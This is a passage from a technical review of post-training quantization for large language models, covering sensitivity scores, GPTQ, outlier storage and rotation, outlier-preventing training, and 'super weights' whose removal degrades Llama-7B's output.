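This formula is closely related to the one for a single layer. *ScaleBITS* (Li, Chou and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for giving different parts of a model different numbers of bits, notes that the gradient for the weight in row *r* and column *c* is δ<sub>r</sub>x<sub>c</sub>, where δ<sub>r</sub> measures how steeply the loss responds to output *r* and x<sub>c</sub> is the input. The Fisher score therefore averages δ<sub>r</sub>²x<sub>c</sub>², whereas the single-layer formula uses x<sub>c</sub>² and treats all outputs as equally important. In Google's Gemma2-9B, the most sensitive weights lie in a few rows as well as a few columns. *ScaleBITS* suggests that earlier work found only the columns because it measured sensitivity without δ<sub>r</sub>.

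Quantization works somewhat better when it takes the final loss into account. When Kim and colleagues chose the eight values that weights can take in a three-bit LLaMA-7B to limit the increase in final loss, instead of the error in each layer's output, perplexity fell by up to about 0.3.

The diagonal approximation ignores all interactions between weights. Suppose two inputs are always equal, with a mean square of 1, and rounding changes their weights by +0.03 and −0.03. The approximation gives an output error of 0.0018, but the actual error is zero because the two changes cancel. If both changes were +0.03, the actual error would be 0.0036. Dettmers and colleagues make the same objection to simple sensitivity scores, noting that a correlated weight can almost entirely offset another weight's large rounding error.

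The whole expansion also assumes small errors. An output shift of 37 is far too large for a gradient and curvature measured at the original weights to be trusted, so the formula is least reliable for clipped outliers with large inputs, especially super weights.

### How GPTQ uses the interactions

The off-diagonal terms can also help a quantizer. GPTQ, which Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) introduced in *GPTQ*, deliberately uses later weights to cancel the errors of earlier ones. It first runs a small sample of text, the calibration text, through the model and records the inputs to each layer, from which it computes H. It then works through the matrix one column at a time:

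1. It rounds every weight in column *q* to the nearest value on a fixed grid.
2. It divides each rounding error by the entry [H<sup>−1</sup>]<sub>qq</sub>.
3. It adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded, in proportion to column *q* of H<sup>−1</sup>, so that they offset as much of the error as possible.

If the remaining weights could take any value, the output error left over from rounding weight *w<sub>q</sub>* would be

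(*w<sub>q</sub>* − *ŵ<sub>q</sub>*)² / [H<sup>−1</sup>]<sub>qq</sub>.

For example, suppose the inputs to two weights each have a mean square of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. If rounding raises one weight by 0.04, lowering the other by 0.036 minimizes the expected squared output error, reducing it by 81%, from 0.0016 to 0.0003. The second weight must also be rounded later, and GPTQ adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for that error.

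Kim and colleagues report a WikiText perplexity of 25.61 for three-bit LLaMA-7B with round-to-nearest and 7.55 with GPTQ, compared with 5.68 for the original model. Round-to-nearest gives every weight the smallest possible error on a given grid. GPTQ's total weight error therefore can't be lower on that grid, but it damages the model much less because its errors partly cancel in each layer's output.

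Frantar and colleagues found that the order in which GPTQ rounds the weights usually makes little difference, but LLaMA-7B was an exception. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that three-bit GPTQ with groups of 128 weights reached a perplexity of 8.81 on that model, worse than the 7.01 of round-to-nearest. Reordering the columns according to their inputs lowered GPTQ's perplexity to 6.53.

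### Early tests of size against effect

In 2023 and 2024, several groups tested which weights are most important to preserve during quantization. The models they used are now old, but their experiments shaped later methods.

The best known is in *AWQ*. The experimenters stored OPT models, an early open family from Meta, in three bits with groups of 128. They kept 1% of the weight channels (whole columns of a matrix) in 16 bits, and chose the columns by the size of their inputs, by the size of their weights or at random. The WikiText perplexities were:

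| Model | Original | All weights in three bits | 1% kept, by input size | 1% kept, by weight size | 1% kept, at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 14.62 | 119.00 | 16.91 | 98.55 | 109.38 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.86 | 23.54 | 11.39 | 22.37 | 24.23 |
| OPT-13B | 10.13 | 46.04 | 10.43 | 48.96 | 42.00 |

Choosing which weights to protect by their size was hardly better than choosing at random, and for the largest model it was worse than protecting none. Nearly all the recoverable damage came from the columns with large inputs. Protecting just 0.1% of columns, chosen by input size, lowered OPT-6.7B's perplexity to 11.58.

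The test provides little evidence about isolated outlier weights, a limitation that summaries tend to omit. It ranked columns by their overall norm, which one outlier barely changes in a long column. In a column of 4,096 weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, adding a weight of 0.8 raises the norm by only 18%. The method also had more damage to repair in OPT than is usual. The same three-bit format raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity only from 5.47 to 6.66.

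Lee and colleagues scored each column by multiplying its diagonal entry in H by its summed squared rounding error, and called the highest-scoring columns weak columns. A few weak columns caused a large share of the output error, though weak columns don't necessarily contain the largest weights.

One of Lee and colleagues' results reproduces the clipping example in a real model, OPT-6.7B. Adding clipping to ordinary three-bit GPTQ raised the model's perplexity from 12.88 to 48.26. When they first set the weak columns aside in 16 bits, clipping the remaining weights lowered perplexity from 12.14 to 11.21. They attribute the severe damage to clipping exceptionally large values in the weak columns of the query and key matrices. In those columns, large weights did coincide with large inputs. Elsewhere in the model, the quantizer could safely clip the largest weights to get a finer grid.

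Kim and colleagues chose the eight values of a three-bit grid by clustering the individual weights, which puts more values where more weights lie. When the clustering counted every weight equally, LLaMA-7B reached a perplexity of 18.08 on C4, a large collection of web text. Counting each weight in proportion to its Fisher score lowered the perplexity to 7.75, close to the original model's 7.08. Both versions used the same number of bits per weight, so the gain came entirely from moving rounding error away from sensitive weights.

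In a further test with equal-weight clustering, storing only the most sensitive 0.05% of weights in 16 bits reduced perplexity from 18.08 to 8.10. Also removing the largest 0.4% of weights reduced it to 7.61. This comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of sensitivity from that of size, because some of the sensitive weights may also have been outliers that shifted the grid towards their own values.

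Dettmers and colleagues decide which weights to keep in 16 bits by measuring output error. For every weight in a group, their method computes the error twice, once with the weight included and once with it set aside and the grid refitted to the others. If setting the weight aside lowers the error by more than a threshold, the method stores it in 16 bits. A weight can qualify because its own rounding disturbs the output or because it widens the grid, which makes the rounding of important neighbours coarser.

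*SpQR* mapped sensitivity in LLaMA-65B and found whole rows and columns of sensitive weights, stripes 128 weights wide that matched single attention heads, and scattered individual weights. It attributes some of the scattered ones to GPTQ itself, because when GPTQ rounds the last columns, few unrounded weights remain that it can adjust to compensate for the errors. For the same storage, keeping individually chosen weights in 16 bits reduced perplexity more than keeping whole rows or columns. Much of the sensitivity is therefore too localized to capture by selecting whole channels, as *AWQ* does.

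### Size against sensitivity in newer tests

Comparisons from 2026 still favour sensitivity, but by smaller and less consistent margins. *FAMPWQ* (2026) varies the number of bits per weight across a model's layers, with an average of 3.5. Perplexity rose by 0.42 with a Fisher-based allocation, 0.85 with an allocation by weight size and 1.19 with a random one. Allocating by size therefore achieved a little under half of the Fisher score's improvement over random allocation. The Fisher score also correlated with the perplexity increase that each layer caused, at 0.91 in LLaMA-7B and 0.88 in Qwen2.5-7B.

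Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, kept 5% or 10% of weight groups in 16 bits, stored the rest in four bits, and measured the share of programming problems the model solved. LLaMA3.2-3B solved an average of 29.2% when the 16-bit groups were chosen at random, 29.7% when they were chosen by the size of their weights, and 34.8% when they were chosen by a second-order score. Their own score, the weight multiplied by its gradient, reached 35.2%. On Gemma3-12B, all four averages fell between 52.3% and 53.3%, too close to rank the methods reliably. A larger model may lose so little at four bits that it hardly matters which weights stay in 16 bits.

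Datta and colleagues also set small numbers of weights to zero. Removing about 1,500 weights with extreme weight-times-gradient scores, or one in two million, brought LLaMA3.2-3B's accuracy close to zero on most of their tests. Removing the same number of weights with the highest or lowest values did less damage. In one arithmetic example, Qwen3-4B repeated a single name endlessly after 8,000 weights chosen by weight-times-gradient score were removed, but it still answered correctly when the same number were chosen by value or gradient alone. Zeroing a weight is a far larger change than rounding a typical one, so this experiment shows which weights the model depends on but doesn't measure how much four-bit storage would harm them.

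The main apparent counter-example is *QMC* (Pandey, Park and colleagues, 2026), whose method selects outliers purely by size, uses no calibration text and stores them at five bits while compressing the other weights further. On Hymba-Instruct-1.5B, a small hybrid model, it gives a perplexity of 12.54 or 13.27, depending on the memory hardware simulated, compared with 11.87 for the original model and 49.10 for ordinary four-bit rounding. However, the ordinary rounding used one scale for a whole channel. Removing the largest weights from a channel allows the rest to be rounded more finely, whether or not the largest weights' own values matter to the output. *QMC* does not test whether selecting weights by a sensitivity score would work better with the same storage.

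Weight size is a good guide to which errors do harm when groups are large and the quantization grid must cover every weight in a group. Once the grid is fine enough, inputs and gradients better indicate which remaining errors do harm.

Sensitivity scores can mislead because they change as quantization proceeds. *ScaleBITS* stored Gemma2-9B in three bits and restored one layer at a time to 16 bits to see which layer helped most. Scores computed from the original model did not predict the order of the layers' gains, including the second-order scores used by Kim and colleagues and by Dettmers and colleagues. Scores computed from the quantized model's gradients predicted the order correctly but overstated the gains. The gradient is no longer near zero in the quantized model, so the gradient term, which the earlier methods drop, dominates.

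Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *G²PTQ*, make a similar criticism of methods descended from GPTQ, which they describe as the standard approach. Some of these methods use only one layer's output, while others use the whole model's loss but compute the Hessian only once. *G²PTQ* recalculates the gradient and the Hessian before it quantizes each transformer block. Simpler measures are still in use. For example, *MXSens* (2026) ranks columns by their summed squared inputs, which are the diagonal of H.

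### How calibration text shapes the ranking

Every score based on inputs or gradients is an average over a sample of text, so a weight that the model uses constantly gets a high score, while a weight used only to recall a rare fact may get a very low one.

Suppose an input channel is zero except on one token in a million, where it reaches 50 because the text mentions an obscure person. Its mean square is 2,500 divided by a million, or 0.0025. An ordinary input with a mean square of 1 appears 400 times more important, yet on the token that activates the rare channel, an error in that channel's weight changes the output 50 times as much as an equal error in the ordinary input's weight. Dettmers and colleagues measured sensitivity on 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about 262,000 tokens. A sample of that size would miss a one-in-a-million token about 77% of the time, and the weight's measured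 importance would then be zero.

Spreading a fact over many channels, as in the associative memory that Garcia and colleagues analyze, does not necessarily protect it from quantization error. GPTQ minimizes **e**<sup>⊤</sup>H**e**, so it leaves errors in combinations of inputs that the calibration text seldom produces. A rare question may produce such a combination, even if common text uses each channel in it.

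Methods that fit the weights closely to the calibration text should depend on it most, and experiments support this. *AWQ* compared calibration on PubMed medical abstracts with calibration on Enron company emails, using a three-bit OPT-6.7B. With GPTQ, calibrating on one collection and testing on the other, rather than using the same collection for both, raised perplexity by 2.3 on the abstracts and 4.9 on the emails. With AWQ, which uses only the average size of each input channel in the calibration text, the increases were 0.6 and 0.5. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025), which studied models trained to reason step by step, found that the subject of the calibration text affected GPTQ but not the other methods tested.

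Other results suggest that the calibration sample hardly matters. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), which describes a one-bit method, varied the number of calibration samples from 32 to 512 and changed the random seed that selected them, and perplexity stayed within a narrow range. But all the samples came from C4 and the test measured average perplexity on WikiText, so the experiment would not reveal the loss of facts that are rare in both datasets.

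The closest direct evidence on rare items comes from speech recognition. *TARQ* (2026) examined eight models and found that rare tokens accounted for only a small fraction of the diagonal of H, summed over all inputs. Across several quantization methods, errors increased more on rare words than on common ones. For Whisper-base, an OpenAI speech model, further optimization substantially reduced the layer-by-layer error on the calibration data, but accuracy on rare words sometimes got worse. Averaging over inputs would also disadvantage the recall of rare facts, although recalling a fact is a different task from recognizing a word.

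More calibration text of the same kind would reduce the chance of missing a rare channel altogether, but that channel would still carry just as little weight in the average. *When Lower Reconstruction Loss Hurts* (2026) proves a more general version of this point. If the quantized weights that minimize the expected layer error differ from those that minimize the model's actual loss, extra samples only make the quantizer more likely to choose the wrong ones.

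Choosing the calibration text differently may help more. *Coverage-Based Calibration for Post-Training Quantization via Weighted Set Cover over Outlier Channels* (2026) selects samples that together activate as many outlier channels as possible, instead of samples that represent typical text, and attributes its improvements to this wider coverage. However, the selection still depends on unusually large activations, which text about a rare fact may not produce.

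## Storing outliers separately, spreading them out or preventing them

Clipping an outlier and stretching the grid to reach it both keep the outlier on the same grid as its neighbours. Developers avoid both by storing the largest weights separately, rewriting a matrix so that none of its weights is large, or training the model so that fewer outliers form. If the model still works afterwards, it did not need its outliers in their original form.

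### Keeping the largest weights in 16 bits

Separate storage splits a weight matrix into two parts, so that

Wx ≈ W<sub>low</sub>x + W<sub>out</sub>x.

W<sub>low</sub> holds the four-bit weights. W<sub>out</sub> holds the outliers in 16 bits and is zero everywhere else. The file must also record each outlier's position. Lin and colleagues cut the matrix into tiles of at most 256 by 256 weights, so that the row and column numbers take eight bits each. Each outlier therefore takes 32 bits, 16 for its value and 16 for its position, plus a little extra data for each tile. Storing 0.3% of the weights this way adds 0.003 × 32, or about 0.1 bit per weight, and storing 1% adds about 0.3.

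The improvement that Lin and colleagues report for LLaMA3-8B, from a perplexity of 6.896 to 5.979, comes from comparing GPTQ with SpQR, the method of Dettmers and colleagues. They ran the same comparison on Qwen2.5-14B:

| Version | LLaMA3-8B, size in GiB | LLaMA3-8B, perplexity | Qwen2.5-14B, size in GiB | Qwen2.5-14B, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.96 | 5.538 | 27.51 | 4.741 |
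| GPTQ, no outliers kept | 5.34 | 6.896 | 9.30 | 5.191 |
| SpQR, fewest outliers kept | 5.70 | 5.979 | 10.01 | 5.152 |
| SpQR, most outliers kept | 6.06 | 5.925 | 10.73 | 5.092 |

Switching LLaMA3-8B from GPTQ to SpQR takes an extra 0.36 GiB and closes about two thirds of the perplexity gap to the original model. Spending another 0.36 GiB entirely on more outliers lowers perplexity by only another 0.054. One possible explanation is that a few outliers cause nearly all the harm. Another is that much of the first improvement is unrelated to outliers, since SpQR was designed for smaller groups than GPTQ normally uses, and it selects weights by output error, not by size. The same switch closes less than a tenth of the gap in Qwen2.5-14B.

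Separate storage also slows the model down. When generating eight texts at once, the quantized LLaMA3-8B produced 138.5 tokens per second with no outliers to process, 90.7 when a general-purpose library processed them, and 114.4 with a program that Lin and colleagues wrote for the purpose. The 16-bit model produced 56.9. Jokar says most developers chose other methods because of this slowdown, which occurs because scattered 16-bit weights break up the uniform multiplication that chips perform fastest.

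### Two effects in one result

In the 128-weight example, storing the 0.8 weight separately works better than stretching the grid only because the other 127 weights get finer steps, and better than clipping almost entirely because the outlier keeps its value. When a paper reports lower perplexity after "preserving" outliers, either effect could be the cause.

An experimenter could separate them by varying the two things independently. For the example group, the four combinations give these summed squared errors:

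| | Other weights on the fine grid | Other weights on the coarse grid |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier exact | 0.0007 | 0.051 |
| Outlier cut to 0.056 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The experimenter would apply each combination throughout a model and measure perplexity and closed-book question answering. A difference between the columns would show how much the ordinary weights need a fine grid, and a difference between the rows would show how much the model needs the outliers' own values. The squared errors can't show either, because they don't account for the inputs. Another version should use the same amount of storage to keep randomly chosen weights, to check that the benefit depends on which weights the quantizer keeps.

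Pandey and colleagues come close to one part of this test. Their method puts the largest weights on a five-bit grid and the rest on a three-bit grid. Without the memory noise they simulate elsewhere, LLaMA-3.2-3B reached a perplexity of 10.43, compared with 20.93 for ordinary four-bit rounding, 10.57 for GPTQ and 9.27 for the original model. The method therefore works without keeping large weights at 16 bits. But the recommended setting counts 30% of all weights as outliers, so the result is little evidence about the few extreme ones. The reported compression corresponds to 3.6 bits per weight, which does not include a record of which weights are outliers. If their positions are random, that record would take almost 0.9 bits per weight.

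*Scaled Outer Product* (Killian, 2026) treats the two problems separately. It first removes large weights from the quantization grid and stores them exactly. It then weights the remaining errors by the size of the inputs and stores corrections for the worst ones, whatever the size of the weights they affect.

### Spreading an outlier over many weights

Rotation removes outliers without storing anything extra. Let R be an orthogonal matrix, which means that multiplying by R and then by its transpose R<sup>⊤</sup> changes nothing. Then

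Wx = (WR<sup>⊤</sup>)(Rx).

The quantizer stores WR<sup>⊤</sup> instead of W, and the model feeds it Rx instead of x. Before rounding, the output is exactly the same.

A common choice for R is a Hadamard matrix, whose entries differ only in sign. With four weights, each entry is ½ or −½, and a row (0.8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4). The same matrix turns an input of (3, 1, 0, 2) into (3, 0, 1, 2), and the output is 2.4 with or without R.

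In the 128-weight example, each entry of R is 1/√128, or 0.088, with a plus or minus sign. The outlier therefore contributes about 0.07 to every one of the 128 new weights. The ordinary weights mix with one another, and their mixture still has a standard deviation of about 0.02. The largest new weight is then roughly 0.07 + 0.056, or 0.127, and the step is 0.127/7, or 0.018. The summed squared error is

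128 × 0.018² / 12 ≈ 0.0035,

about a fifteenth of the original 0.051. The crest factor falls from 10.9 to 1.7.

Undoing the rotation after rounding spreads the error evenly over the original weights, at about 0.005 each, without changing the total. The outlier returns to 0.8, give or take 0.005. The other weights, which all rounded to zero on the stretched grid, now keep most of their values. Storing the outlier separately is still five times as accurate in this example, because the rotated grid has to cover the share of the outlier that rotation adds to every weight.

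Rotating the residual stream need not add computation when the model runs, because a developer can merge both R and R<sup>⊤</sup> into the neighbouring matrices before saving the model. Elsewhere, the model has to rotate its activations for every token. *CodeQuant2* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) combines rotation with scaling, which uses a diagonal matrix in place of R. Scaling shrinks a column of weights and enlarges the matching input by the same factor, so it can move an outlier between the weights and the activations but does not spread it out.

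*OSAQ* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on LLaMA2-7B, whose original perplexity is 5.47. At three bits with one scale per row, perplexity was 539 with round-to-nearest, 8.37 with GPTQ, and 6.50 with QuIP, which adds rotation to a rounding procedure much like GPTQ's. At four bits, QuIP was slightly worse than GPTQ, at 5.94 versus 5.83. On LLaMA3-8B, rotation still helped at four bits, with perplexity of 6.50 for QuIP and 7.00 for GPTQ.

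The benefit of rotation also depends on the number format. The crest factors that Chen and colleagues measured suggest that rotation helps less when blocks are small, and uneven grids such as FP4 reduce the benefit further. Jokar reports that in MXFP4, a version of FP4 whose block scales must be powers of two, one fixed rotation across the whole vector does severe harm, while a rotation confined to each block helps, but does not explain the difference. Released models also differ in whether they use rotation. Several large four-bit models from 2025 and 2026 do not rotate their weights and instead rely on group scales, extra precision for sensitive matrices and adjustments during training.

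### Whether a weight is an outlier depends on the basis

Applying the four-by-four Hadamard matrix from the example twice returns the original row, so the matrix can also turn (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), which has no outlier, into (0.8, 0, 0, 0), which has one. The two rows compute the same function of the text but are written in different bases, or sets of coordinates, and only one row contains a large number.

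This makes it harder to infer that a large weight stores a particular fact. Suppose a model could answer some question only because of the 0.8 weight. After rotation and before rounding, it would still give the same answer, but no single stored number would correspond to that weight. Setting any one of the new weights to zero would remove less than 1% of the outlier's squared value. Removing the whole outlier would require changing all 128 weights by about 0.07, each in the right direction.

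The argument has limits because the network does not treat all bases alike. In the feed-forward layer, the nonlinear function σ and the entry-by-entry product act on each hidden number separately, so rotating the vector before those steps would change the result. Each column of the down-projection therefore corresponds to a particular hidden number, even if the quantizer rotates the hidden vector afterwards. Rotation also preserves the length of the example row, which stays at 0.83, and the singular values of the whole matrix, which measure how strongly it amplifies different directions. An outlier may reflect a direction that the model amplifies unusually strongly, and rotation preserves that direction. A claim about what an outlier stores would have to be about this direction or the hidden number that feeds it, since the size of the stored weight can change without changing the model's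 behaviour.

### Absorbing outliers where the loss is flat

Unlike rotation, *OSAQ* changes what the matrix computes, but in ways that make almost no difference to the loss. In the simplest case, two inputs are always equal, so only the sum of their weights matters. Replacing weights of 0.8 and 0 with 0.4 and 0.4 then halves the largest weight without changing the output for these inputs.

For a real layer, the method works as follows:

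1. It runs calibration text through the model and estimates the layer's Hessian.
2. It finds the directions in which the curvature is close to zero. In one attention matrix of LLaMA2-7B, many such directions together account for only about 0.01% of the total.
3. It adds a mixture of these directions to each row of weights. A formula chooses the mixture that best shrinks the row's largest weights, with penalties for large corrections and for shifting the whole row one way.
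4. GPTQ or another quantizer rounds the result.

Because the correction becomes part of the stored weights, it doesn't slow the model down. With three bits and one scale per row, it lowered the perplexity of LLaMA2-7B under GPTQ from 8.37 to 6.75. The improvement was smaller with groups of 128 (6.29 to 6.07) and on top of QuIP's rotation (6.50 to 6.37). This is consistent with the correction working mainly by narrowing the grid, since small groups and rotation already narrow it somewhat.

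The most informative result for outliers comes from applying the correction to the unquantized 16-bit model, which raised its perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.52. On average text, then, the model does not need the exact values of its largest weights, as long as other weights compensate.

The correction may cause errors that average text doesn't reveal, because a direction that looks flat on the calibration text could matter for a rare question. GPTQ similarly leaves errors in seldom-used combinations of inputs. *OSAQ* checks whether WikiText and C4 produce the same flat directions, and reports alignments of 0.967 to 0.977, where 1 is a perfect match. But each figure is the maximum singular value, which describes only the best-matching direction in the two sets, so the other directions could differ considerably.

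Accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, also recovered much less than perplexity did. At three bits, the correction closed more than half of the perplexity gap between GPTQ and the original LLaMA2-7B, but it raised the MMLU score only from 29.3% to 30.9%. The original model scored 42.2%, and guessing would give 25%.

### Training with a different optimizer

Most research on preventing outliers measures activations, so it provides only indirect evidence about large weights. One suspected cause of outliers is the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates during training. Adam, the usual choice, scales each weight's update according to the size of that weight's past gradients. Because it treats each coordinate separately, rotating the matrices before training would change how the model trains.

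Muon, a newer optimizer, computes each update from the gradient of a whole weight matrix. If the gradient is G = UΣV<sup>⊤</sup>, where U and V contain directions and Σ contains their strengths, Muon updates the weights in proportion to UV<sup>⊤</sup>, which gives every direction the same strength. Rotating the gradient to RG rotates the update to RUV<sup>⊤</sup>, so Muon has no preferred basis in which outliers would build up.

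Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, combined Muon with two changes to the model. They replaced the separate scale for each channel in the normalization layers with a single scale, and added a matrix that redistributes outliers from the token embeddings, the vectors with which the model starts. They then trained models of 1.4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten tests:

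| Training | Excess kurtosis of activations | Unquantized | Four-bit weights, eight-bit activations | Four-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 41.5 | 39.7 | 26.8 |
| Muon alone | 1,575.12 | 41.5 | 40.0 | 29.0 |
| Muon with both changes | 0.04 | 41.4 | 40.6 | 37.5 |

The second-to-last column is more relevant to weights than the last. When only the weights were reduced to four bits, the Adam model lost 1.8 points and the outlier-free model lost 0.8, so most of the large gap in the last column comes from rounding activations. Rotation after training can recover much of the same benefit. In another of Park and colleagues' tests with four-bit weights and activations, a learned rotation lowered perplexity from 14,476 to 14.94 for the Adam model and from 45.92 to 13.66 for the outlier-free model.

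A model with smaller outliers can still quantize poorly. In *Beyond Outliers*, Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues (2025) trained models with six optimizers until they reached the same loss, then rounded weights and activations to four bits. Muon produced the smallest activation outliers, measured as the ratio of the largest value to the median, and Shampoo, another optimizer that works on whole matrices, produced the largest. At 1.5 billion weights, the Muon model scored 47.75% on average after quantization, compared with 62.51% for AdamW, a variant of Adam, and 63.88% for Shampoo.

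Vlassis and colleagues explain this by splitting the total error at each layer into the error from earlier layers, the error that the layer's own rounding adds, and the interaction between the two. An outlier ratio reflects only the rounding error in a single layer, not how strongly later layers amplify it.

*Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found that models optimized with Muon lost less performance at four bits than models optimized with Adam, even though their weight distributions were nearly identical. The optimizer therefore doesn't seem to affect quantization through the sizes of the weights either. The Muon models' activations had lower kurtosis on four benchmarks.

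### Giving the model another way to do the outliers' job

Attention may produce outliers because each attention head must distribute a fixed total of attention among the tokens. Even when a head's output would not be useful, its attention must go somewhere, and models learn to direct it to the first token, from which the head reads almost nothing. Researchers call this an attention sink, and massive activations on that token help create it.

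Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a learned number between 0 and 1, so the gate can reduce that output directly. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), a separate gate for each head cut the first token's share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8% and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. The tests covered models of up to 15 billion weights. A gate shared by all heads also reduced the activations, but the first token kept 30.1% of the attention. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025), which compared several kinds of gate, concludes that attention sinks can exist without massive activations.

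The gate has to respond to the text. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found in experiments that a fixed gate suppressed neither sinks nor massive activations. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that gating makes low-bit quantization possible where standard models fail, but notes that researchers have no common way to measure its effect.

In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that outliers in the residual stream play a similar role through normalization, shrinking the other channels while contributing little themselves. A normalization layer divides every channel by the root mean square of all channels, then multiplies each by a learned factor. If 2,047 channels have magnitude 1 and one has magnitude 100, the root mean square is about 2.4, so the ordinary channels shrink to 0.41. The division leaves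 the outlier at 41, but a learned factor of 0.006, a value that Qiu and colleagues observed for such channels, reduces it to 0.25.

Their experiments support this account, showing that the model needed the rescaling but could do it without outliers. When they capped the activations of a two-billion-weight model at 100, training failed, and a cap of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Adding gates to both attention and normalization reduced the largest activation from about 6,000 to about 430 and lowered the loss from 1.964 to 1.951.

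Another variant multiplied each channel by a learned number just before normalization. This also reduced the activation outliers, because the stored parameters amplified the values instead. A model with smaller activation outliers may therefore have larger parameters in some places.

### Whether models with fewer outliers know less

Preventing outliers did not make unquantized models noticeably worse on broad measures, as would be expected if the outliers held knowledge that a model could not store elsewhere. Park and colleagues' outlier-free model scored 41.4, against 41.5 for the model trained with Adam, and Qiu and colleagues' gated models had a lower loss than the ungated one. *TWEO*, which adds a penalty for extreme activations to the training loss, reduced them from more than 10,000 to less than 20, and its models performed about as well as an ordinary 16-bit baseline.

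Broad measures could miss rare facts, which *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) examines directly. Like Garcia and colleagues, it analyzes a memory matrix that is a sum of one term per fact. Common facts dominate the matrix's gradient, but Muon gives all directions equal strength, so it can learn rare facts at the same rate as common ones if their directions do not overlap. In the experiments, Muon learned rare and common facts more evenly than Adam. However, Muon alone left almost as many activation outliers as Adam in Park and colleagues' runs, so its better recall of rare facts is not evidence about models without outliers.

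Park and colleagues also trained both models on a trillion tokens and tested them with four-bit weights and activations. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the outlier-free model answered 7.8% correctly and the Adam model answered none correctly. The Adam model was also close to guessing on most of the multiple-choice tests, so its zero reflects a general breakdown rather than the loss of particular facts. The comparison of 41.4 with 41.5 doesn't have that problem, but it averages ten tests, of which only TriviaQA asks for facts without offering answers to choose from.

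## Single weights whose removal stops a model from writing coherent text

A model that works without thousands of its largest weights may still depend on a single one. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) reported a milder version of this in BERT, an older family of models that fill in missing words instead of continuing a text. BERT's normalization layers multiply each channel by a learned scaling factor and add a learned bias. In a few channels, both numbers were unusually large in many layers. Zeroing 48 of these numbers in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, raised its loss from 1.99 to 7.85, while zeroing 48 random ones raised it only to 2.00. In BERT-base, zeroing two outlier channels raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Selecting the 24 largest biases by size alone and zeroing them along with their scaling factors raised it only to 3.42.

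The damage depended on the task. Removing channel 308 lowered BERT-base's score by 23.4 points on a sentence-similarity test but only 2.2 on a grammar test, while removing channel 381 lowered the scores by 4.4 and 22.2 points respectively. When the researchers zeroed both channels before training the model on each task, instead of afterwards, it lost at most 2.9 points on any test. The model could learn the tasks nearly as well without those channels, so the earlier differences don't show that each channel holds a particular skill.

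### From one weight to the next word

Yu and colleagues found single weights with an even stronger effect in models that generate text. They located each weight by looking for matching spikes in the input and output of a down-projection, then set it to zero and repeated the search until the largest activations had mostly disappeared.

In Llama-7B, the super weight affects the output through four steps:

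1. In the third layer, the gate and the up-projection together produce a large hidden number at position 7003, typically on the first token.
2. The super weight multiplies this number, and the layer adds the result to channel 3968 of the residual stream. This is the massive activation, which Yu and colleagues call a super activation.
3. The residual stream carries the value through the later layers at almost constant size.
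4. At the output, the model gives less probability to stopwords, meaning very common words and punctuation marks, than it would without the super weight.

Zeroing the super weight shrank the massive activation by 75%, so the weight causes most of that activation but not all of it. Across 500 prompts, removing the weight made "the" about twice as likely, the full stop five times as likely and the comma ten times as likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

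Apple, where most of the paper's authors work, suggests in a summary that super weights help determine which meaningful words a model produces. The results also fit a more general failure to use context. Without context, the best guess about the next word is a very common word, so any such failure would shift probability towards stopwords. A top prediction of 9% also indicates general uncertainty, not the loss of one fact about winter.

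Fine-tuning does not seem to change where these weights are. The instruction-following versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have super weights at the same coordinates as the original models.

### How the test format changes the apparent loss

Zeroing the super weight cut Llama-7B's average score on seven tests from 70.11 to 35.14 and raised its WikiText perplexity from 5.67 to 1,211. When Yu and colleagues instead zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of them larger than the super weight, the average fell only to 69.22 and perplexity rose only to 6.08.

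The seven tests differ in how many points a model can earn by guessing. To correct for this, the table divides the damaged model's margin over guessing by the intact model's margin:

| Test | Guessing | Intact | Super weight zeroed | Share of margin kept | Zeroed, activation restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 25 | 41.81 | 19.80 | none | 26.60 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 75.29 | 39.60 | 29% | 54.63 |
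| HellaSwag | 25 | 56.93 | 30.68 | 18% | 56.93 |
| LAMBADA | about 0 | 73.51 | 0.52 | 1% | 12.79 |
| PIQA | 50 | 78.67 | 59.90 | 35% | 67.95 |
| SciQ | 25 | 94.60 | 39.40 | 21% | 61.70 |
| Winogrande | 50 | 70.01 | 56.12 | 31% | 70.01 |

The uncorrected scores understate the loss on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can tell which of two nouns a pronoun refers to. The model keeps 80% of its Winogrande score before the correction but only 31% after it, similar to ARC-Easy and PIQA. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, it keeps less than 1% of its uncorrected score. Comparing the two uncorrected results could suggest that the super weight matters for completing passages but hardly at all for resolving pronouns.

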